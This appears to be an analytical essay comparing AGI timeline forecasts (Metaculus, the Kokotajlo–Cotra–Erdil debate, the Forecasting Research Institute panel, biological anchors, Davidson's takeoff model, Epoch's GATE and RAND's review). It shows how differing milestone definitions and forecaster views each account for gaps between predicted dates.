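The mid-2026 median forecasts for these milestones are September 2027 and November 2030, a little over three years apart. Exam questions and short programming problems are no longer much of an obstacle, so the later date probably depends mostly on the longer Turing test and the model car assembly. An AI could solve famous mathematical problems and still miss the later milestone because it failed to assemble the car with a robot. Neither milestone requires doing a job for months, so a system could reach both without being a mature AGI.

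The medians also move a lot over time. In March 2026, ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gave a Metaculus date of about November 2033 for "strong AGI". If this was the "general" AI question, its median shifted to a date three years earlier within a few months, which is about the same as the gap between the two milestones. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so the two groups of forecasters aren't identical.

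In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about both AGI and superintelligence. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, while 5.9 percent thought superintelligence did. Another 24.3 percent expected AGI within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five, and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers given the same definition can still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

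### Three forecasters and one milestone

In 2023 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, invited Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch to a three-hour written debate. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on AI timelines. All three forecast the year in which AI would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. This milestone is close to mature AGI, but it doesn't require AI to be adopted or to be capable of most physical work.

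Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to forecast a weaker milestone than she did, but thought using the same question mostly removed this difference.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power is needed to train sufficiently capable AI and when developers will have it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was at least several hundred times lower, partly because he gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain and thought AI could learn long projects mostly by practising short tasks. In his example, training might involve 100 trillion examples of predicting what happens next, but only 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about 12 days.

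Cotra thought developers would need larger models and more tinkering. Language models weren't very good at learning from examples in a prompt, and they were easy to trick. She had also expected better products by then, and took their absence as a sign that making things work in practice is slow and painful. Kokotajlo admitted he too had expected the industry to move faster. But he thought much of the delay came from making products for ordinary customers, so an AI company could use the same abilities internally much sooner.

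In 2023, developers could still increase spending quickly by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably get there before then, while Cotra thought the milestone would more likely come afterwards, which spread her forecast over a longer period.

Erdil disagreed about how far to trust the model. He gave a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would look back and find that such a model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of this. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

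An example shows how this can turn 13 years into 40. Suppose Cotra's model gives a 90 percent chance that AI reaches the milestone within 40 years, and that the chance is only 10 percent if the model is wrong. Someone who thinks the model is equally likely to be right or wrong would average the two and get a 50 percent chance within 40 years, so their median is 40 years.

Erdil also thought Kokotajlo left too little room for unexpected problems, since projects usually take longer than people plan. Kokotajlo replied that this rule doesn't apply to extrapolating a trend. The trend in computer chips, for example, already includes the delays that chipmakers ran into. This is a good reply for the trend, but not for the step from more computing power to AI that can do 99 percent of remote jobs, because that step has no comparable record.

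Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177. He was wary of arguments with wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold increase within 10 or 20 years, because he could find a compelling story for either side and didn't trust himself to judge between them. Kokotajlo thought models and debate were better guides than how wild a conclusion seemed. Even Erdil's date implies that energy use will grow by an average of about 4.6 percent a year for a century and a half, so he still expected AI to bring substantial change. His forecast put 114 years between replacing remote workers and using 1,000 times as much energy, far more than the 36 years between his and Kokotajlo's dates for remote jobs.

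### How the three have updated

All three said their timelines would shorten if they saw much better transfer learning, such as an AI that trained on one type of video game and then quickly learned another. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, though they are weaker evidence about learning a new job.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026). By November 2026 his group gave roughly even odds of TED-AI arriving before 2028. TED-AI is a harder milestone than replacing remote workers, so his current forecast is probably close to his original 2027 median.

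Cotra's forecast has moved earlier. In 2026 she expected AI to beat the best experts at all remote work by the early 2030s, several years before the date she gave in 2023 for an easier milestone. Erdil was still publicly arguing for timelines of several decades when Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 forecasts. The comparison is rough because the newer forecasts use different milestones, but Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts seem to have moved closer together while Erdil's has stayed far from both.

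### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The three people in the debate might be unusual, since Habryka invited them because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a much larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its survey of April and May 2026 used one of the most precise definitions of AGI in any forecast. Under that definition, in each mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

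This is a demanding version of mature AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. An AI company could therefore have AGI for some time before the predicted date if it hadn't released the system or if experts were still arguing about it.

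The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

The experts' unconditional median date for AGI is around 2057 or 2058, later than the 2050 median that assumes AGI arrives by 2100. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80 percent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. An overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to 62.5 percent of the conditional distribution, halfway between the experts' 50 percent date of 2050 and their 75 percent date of 2065. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians of different answers as if they came from one person.

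The range from 2039 to 2065 mostly describes how uncertain a typical expert is, and doesn't show how far experts disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the panel's earlier questions, found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. Since everyone answers the same carefully worded questions, different definitions can't explain much of the disagreement.

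The panel's later dates deserve some scepticism, because AI has tended to progress faster than panellists expected on the questions whose answers are already known. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the best model's 80 percent time horizon on METR's tests would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after that forecast. The researchers in the 2023 survey had expected such a result to take 27 years.

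One early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast, but these surprises are in the same direction. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic came out. An updated median would probably be earlier than 2050, though a definition that requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation could keep it much later than the dates for AI research.

### Comparing the effects of wording and people

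Changing either the wording of the milestone or the forecaster can multiply the predicted wait several times. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthened the wait from 24 years to 93, nearly four times as long. Choosing a later one of Cotra's 2026 milestones can roughly triple the wait. In the debate, where the forecasters considered the same milestone, Cotra's predicted wait was more than three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's.

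A tenfold difference is probably unusual, given how Habryka chose the participants. But readers can't tell from the dates alone whether a threefold difference between two forecasters comes from their definitions or their views about AI.

People can share a definition and still understand it differently, as the survey's 17-year and 34-year answers for HLMI suggest. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the disagreement in the debate, because the participants had three hours to discover it and could mostly say where they differed. Rewording "99 percent of fully remote jobs" would not have settled whether Erdil was right to give the models only a 50 percent chance.

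## How to compare forecasts stage by stage

A forecaster's date for AGI depends on how fast they expect AI to improve and which milestone they have chosen. To separate the two, readers first need to know what each forecaster is measuring. The table places the main scales among the four stages. A question mark marks an uncertain placement, usually because the definition can be read in several ways or covers only one field.

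| Scale | Yardstick | Physical work | Adoption | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Included, if read literally | Not required | Anywhere from baby AGI to almost baby ASI (?) |
| Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Percentile among skilled adults on most tasks | Excluded | Not required | Competent: between baby AGI and mature AGI; Superhuman: baby ASI |
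| Legg's minimal and full AGI | A typical person, then the best human minds | Excluded | Not required | Minimal: between baby AGI and mature AGI; full: between mature AGI and baby ASI (?) |
| Google DeepMind's ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Mostly excluded | Not required | Between baby ASI and mature ASI |
| AI Futures Project's coding and research milestones | How well AI does AI research, and how much it speeds it up | Excluded | Not required | Baby AGI or above (?) |
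| AI Futures Project's TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Excluded | Not required | Between mature AGI and baby ASI |
| Cotra's research milestones | Output of AI research without people | Excluded | Only inside AI companies | Parity: baby AGI, upper end (?); supremacy: mature AGI or above (?) |
| Cotra's production milestones | Output of chips, power and other inputs without people | Included | Included, because the machines have to exist | Adequacy: around mature AGI, plus robots (?); supremacy: between baby ASI and mature ASI (?) |
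| HLMI in the AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | Excluded | Close to baby ASI, plus robots (?) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | A 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | The system must be on sale | Mature AGI |
| Alexander's AGI | Able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Excluded | Forecast separately | Between baby AGI and mature AGI |

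Most of these scales ignore adoption, so people who use different ones are often at least talking about what AI can do. The scales differ more in how they treat physical work. Moving a milestone to another of the four stages can't correct for this difference, because a very intelligent AI could still have too few robots. A forecast that includes physical work needs a separate estimate of how far robots lag behind.

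The yardsticks can also rank the same AI differently. An AI that automated AI research and nothing else would pass the AI Futures Project's early milestones but rank very low on OpenAI's scale, because few people do AI research for a living. The placements assume that AI's other abilities keep improving in the meantime.

Even the more confident placements are approximate. Legg's minimal AGI (median 2028) and Alexander's AGI (median 2034) both fall between baby AGI and mature AGI. Most of the six-year gap is probably real disagreement, but some of it may come from the definitions, because Alexander's milestone includes jobs such as law and accounting that a typical person can't do.

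### Splitting the difference between two dates

Suppose forecaster A says "AGI in 2028" and forecaster B says "AGI in 2040". A means baby AGI and expects mature AGI in 2030, while B means mature AGI and expects baby AGI in 2031.

| | Baby AGI | Mature AGI | Years between the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 (A's "AGI") | 2030 | 2 |
| B | 2031 | 2040 (B's "AGI") | 9 |
| Difference | 3 | 10 | 7 |

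The gap between two headline dates equals the difference between the forecasts for one shared stage plus the expected time between the two stages. A and B differ by 3 years about baby AGI, and B expects mature AGI 9 years after baby AGI, which adds up to 12 years. They differ by 10 years about mature AGI, and A expects 2 years between the stages, which also adds up to 12. The difference in definitions therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 years if we use B's expected time between the stages, but only 2 if we use A's.

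Both calculations are correct, so the gap between the forecasts can't be cleanly divided into definition and disagreement. If B adopted A's definition, the headline dates would be 2028 and 2031. If A adopted B's, they would be 2030 and 2040. Seven years of the gap count as definition in one calculation and as disagreement in the other, because A and B differ by seven years on how long it will take to get from one stage to the other. If both dated baby AGI, their headline dates would not show this real disagreement about AI.

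The more useful calculation depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to know when AI will do much of its office work under supervision can treat A and B as nearly agreeing. But the two forecasts are ten years apart for a government that wants to know when employers will no longer need skilled office workers.

The method works only if both forecasters date at least one shared stage, and many publish only one date. If B had said only "2040", nobody could tell whether B expected baby AGI before or after A did. A forecaster with a later headline date may still date the earlier stage sooner. B might think baby AGI arrived in 2026, two years before A's date, and expect mature AGI 14 years after that. Narayanan holds roughly this view, since he accepts that AGI is already here in a weak sense but thinks humanlike AI is very far away.

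Readers can't reliably fill in a missing date by adding a typical gap to the date the forecaster did give, because the medians of successive gaps don't generally add up to the median of the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of two gaps will last one, two or nine years, with equal probability. Each gap has a median of two years, so the medians add up to four. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the median is ten. If the second gap always lasts as long as the first, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 18 years, and the median is four. So anyone adding gaps has to know how they are related, which forecasters rarely say.

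The two dates should also rest on the same conditions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), for example, specifies that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 on that condition, but sees a 30 percent chance of a long pause first. Their overall chance by 2028 is 35 percent, so their unconditional median is later than 2028 even though the milestone hasn't changed.

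A very precise shared milestone isn't always the best one. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, an essay about uncertainty in AI forecasts, the writer considers the question that Habryka put to the three forecasters in 2023, about AI able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. People who answer it can get stuck on the last 1 percent, such as jobs that only a human may do for reasons of legal responsibility. They then need another forecast to relate the answer to what they care about, such as the deadline for solving alignment. These drawbacks seem acceptable when comparing two forecasters, who could again mean different things if the milestone were vaguer. A looser description of the change that matters may work better for deciding what to do.

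The differences between stages matter more as AI improves. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the problem to driving from New York to Los Angeles. At the start, it hardly matters whether "Los Angeles" means the first suburb, the city centre or the beach. At the first suburb, one passenger can say that they have arrived while another expects an hour more of traffic, and both can be right. When nearly everyone expected AGI to take many decades, a few years between baby AGI and mature AGI made little difference to a forecast. For A, who expects baby AGI in 2028, those years are a large part of the remaining wait.

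### Biological anchors and transformative AI

Three quantitative models with different targets have shaped many of the forecasts people compare. The oldest, Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasts by the research organisation RAND, notes that people often replace this definition with a more concrete test, either that economic growth becomes ten times faster or that AI automates a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. An advanced baby AGI might automate that much cognitive labour, but the growth test would also require widespread adoption and probably robots.

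Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when a developer could afford that much. She based her estimates of the requirement on biology, one on the computation a human brain does in a lifetime and another on all the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. In an older review of forecasting models, Epoch AI reports a median of 2052 for her forecast, with an 8 percent chance by 2030.

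By 2022, Cotra's personal median had moved 12 years earlier, to 2040. According to Epoch AI's review, she had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough, but she had also lowered her bar for what counted as transformative. Even forecasts by the same person may therefore refer to different milestones.

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the original model's error to its estimate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with definitions. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, based largely on one paper about image recognition, and she said then that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The actual figure was closer to 200 percent. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold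 a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the distance to AGI in the model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His main question is how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, which keeps the set of tasks fixed and prevents their weights from changing as AI lowers the price of the work it does.

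"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The milestones require enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace the people, but organisations don't need to have adapted yet. Davidson also counts the mental part of physical jobs, so making sense of what's under a sink is a cognitive task for a plumber, although turning the wrench isn't.

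Davidson's starting point of 20 percent is roughly baby AGI, although it may be less than "much of human cognitive work". He chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, thinking that a few isolated successes such as automated driving could account for 5 percent and that AI at 50 percent might already be transforming the world. His end point is close to mature AGI, except that many narrow systems working together could also get there.

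Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In a simple version of the model, in which people use the AI only for demonstrations, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so the transition takes eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen the transition to about 12 years, and then AI's contributions to research and the economy, which shorten it to about five. When Davidson also allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

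These results show how A and B could have such different gaps. Someone who doubts that AI will help much with research could accept the rest of Davidson's best guesses and expect about 12 years between the stages, while someone who expects the help he models would expect five. In his model, if AGI is easier to develop than expected, it arrives sooner and the gap is also shorter. Subtracting the three-year median gap from his median AGI date of 2043 therefore doesn't give a reliable median for the 20 percent stage.

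The word "takeoff" also refers to different periods. Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, so it begins about where Davidson's ends. Davidson guessed that Bostrom's takeoff would last less than a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a third period, which starts once AI has fully automated AI research. A "three-year takeoff" could refer to any of these periods, and a forecaster could expect one to be slow and another fast without contradiction.

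Davidson's median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gives for biological anchors, although both calculations used the same distribution of training requirements. His was earlier because he assumed that developers would spend more, that AI would speed up research, and that running an AI on many more chips could partly substitute for training a better one. According to Alexander, John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer data and got AGI in 2030. On paper, the forecasts moved from 2053 to 2030 because the assumptions about speed changed, even though biological anchors nominally forecasts transformative AI and Davidson's model forecasts AGI.

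In compute-based forecasting models, a milestone affects the predicted date mainly through the amount of compute it requires. Two milestones with the same requirement therefore get the same date. The models can separate baby AGI from mature AGI only if the forecaster gives each a different requirement, as Davidson did with his factor of 10,000. That factor is a weakly supported guess, and he considered anything from about 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

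### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the share of economically useful tasks that AI has automated, without defining an AGI milestone. This share rises from zero to one as effective compute grows. Automation increases output, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in chips and research. Even under conservative assumptions, the model projects enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation is under way, annual economic growth in the model reaches 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent.

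A date for "most tasks" in this model is not directly comparable with a date for AGI under OpenAI's charter. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025) by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks and leaves out new kinds of work that people might move into. In the model, software replaces human labour in every task without robots, and enough compute and innovation will eventually automate anything. Full automation therefore corresponds to mature AGI plus a complete set of robots, but the model leaves out the work of building them.

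In the model, automating most tasks is also very different from automating all of them. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the tasks complement each other, so a shortage of labour in one holds back the rest. The model combines the labour in each task, *T*<sub>i</sub>, into a total by averaging *T*<sub>i</sub><sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks and raising the result to the power 1/ρ, where ρ is negative. Suppose ρ is −1, every task starts with one unit of human labour, and AI supplies 100 units to each task it automates.

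| Share of tasks automated | Total labour if displaced workers stop working | Total labour if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 53 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

If displaced workers drop out of the workforce, automating half the tasks only doubles total output. Automating 90 percent multiplies output by 9 or by 53, depending on where the workers go. The model's two labour scenarios are these same extremes, and Epoch AI considers neither realistic. Converting a forecast of fast economic growth into a stage of AI therefore requires assumptions about workers as well as about AI.

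Erdil co-wrote the GATE paper, which is compatible with his having expected, in the 2023 debate, to wait 40 years for AI that could replace remote workers. He had given only even odds that compute-based models captured most of what mattered, and Epoch AI recommends treating GATE's results as a qualitative description of how automation could unfold. With the model's default settings, a fifth of the world's output immediately goes to AI, which is plainly unrealistic.

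### One definition for fifteen forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tried to convert existing forecasts to one definition rather than build a model. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how 15 forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. Most come from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Hassabis and Erdil, and one is the Metaculus community's. The definition is met when "most purely cognitive labor is automatable", with AI doing it better, faster and more cheaply than people. That falls between baby AGI and mature AGI, although the "all" in the title suggests mature AGI.

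In 2023 and 2024, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, many of them moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again.

Tracking individual forecasters avoids a problem with group averages, which can change when different people join the group even if nobody has changed their mind. But converting the forecasts to one definition took a good deal of judgement. A companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, explains that the chart includes only forecasters who published at least two forecasts with specific dates, some indication of uncertainty and a similar enough definition. The writer was "pretty generous" about the last condition, and says it's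 very debatable whether the superhuman coder from *AI 2027* is AGI in the same sense as automating 99 percent of remote work. Among the four stages, the coder is closest to baby AGI and the remote-work milestone to mature AGI, so the chart puts forecasts of different stages side by side.

The chart also rounds the dates when people made their forecasts to four points in time, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". People expressed their uncertainty in different ways, so the writer had to guess how to convert them to 80 percent intervals.

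The chart is better evidence of which way each person updated than of whether two people disagree by five years or by ten. If Kokotajlo always dates a weaker milestone than Cotra, the chart exaggerates their disagreement but still correctly shows when each of them updated. The updates can be misleading too, because according to the companion post, people often change their own definitions between forecasts, as Cotra did in 2022. But it's unlikely that everyone who updated in early 2026 switched to a weaker milestone at the same time, so the shift towards earlier dates is probably real.

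### What a review of the field found

RAND's review concludes that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

The review separates three events that a forecast might refer to: an AI with some capability first exists, organisations build it into widely used products, and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Each of these events can be forecast separately for each of the four stages. Baby AGI could change the job market before or after mature AGI exists in a laboratory.

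Prediction markets have their own bias, according to the review. Their questions must be ones that somebody can settle, and such questions usually cover less than people mean by AGI. Narrower targets are easier to reach, so market dates are probably earlier than survey dates even when the participants have the same beliefs. However, Metaculus's "general" AI question also requires the AI to assemble a model car, which makes the target harder to reach and the forecast dates later.

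Careful writers can mix definitions too. The review's summary describes HLMI, the milestone in the AI Impacts survey, as machines outperforming people at every task, which is roughly what the survey asked about. A later chapter defines HLMI as systems that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey, but the chapter applies it to the AI Impacts results. The first definition is close to baby ASI plus robots, while the second is nearer to the middle of the AGI range. A reader who applied the second definition to the survey's date of 2047 would wrongly conclude that researchers expected a much weaker AI to take that long. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers say they had to correct passages that conflated distinct concepts, but they seem to have missed this one.

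Such mistakes can affect decisions. In policy exercises that the review describes, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Sorting people by the stage they take seriously

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* uses stages to sort people as well as forecasts. Someone who has taken the "AI pill" accepts what AI can already do. Taking the "AGI pill" means accepting that AI will soon do a lot more, including most digital work most of the time. Taking the "ASI pill" means expecting AI to do approximately everything better than people within our natural lifetimes. Each pill builds on the one before, so there are four positions, from no pills to all three. Mowshowitz considers only the last two reasonable.

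He distinguishes the AGI and ASI camps by what they expect of everyday life. People who have taken only the AGI pill expect drastic economic and political change, but think daily life will be about as recognisable to us as life in 1926 is. The AGI pill corresponds roughly to the range from baby AGI to mature AGI, and the ASI pill to at least baby ASI.

The scheme helps identify which conversation to have. Someone who last tried a chatbot years ago needs to see what current models can do before a debate about superintelligence can be productive. But the ASI pill combines a stage with a deadline. Someone certain that mature ASI will arrive in 2200 wouldn't have taken it, though they might take the stage very seriously.

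A bigger problem is that sorting opponents by stage can hide a factual dispute. The label "hasn't taken the ASI pill" suggests a failure to face the possibility, which may sometimes be accurate, but Mowshowitz himself describes people who think the practical value of more intelligence will level off. Narayanan defends a version of this view when he argues that people are already near the limit of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks. That is a factual claim, and assigning him to a camp doesn't answer it. Mowshowitz would presumably agree, since his post begins by saying that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do.

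People in the same camp can disagree just as much. Kokotajlo and Byrnes both take superintelligence very seriously, but Kokotajlo expects it to grow out of language models, while Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to overtake them. A and B could also miss a real disagreement. If they attribute nine of the twelve years between their forecasts to definitions and stop there, they won't discuss why one of them expects mature AGI to follow baby AGI in two years and the other in nine.

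Sorting people by their reasons avoids some of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* asks whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI, how quickly capable AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level. For each question, it looks for evidence that could change people's minds. On the first, it suggests watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar tasks, because both sides already expect better benchmark results. On the third, it suggests tracking the share of AI research done by AI. That share could mislead, since the extra automation might be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.
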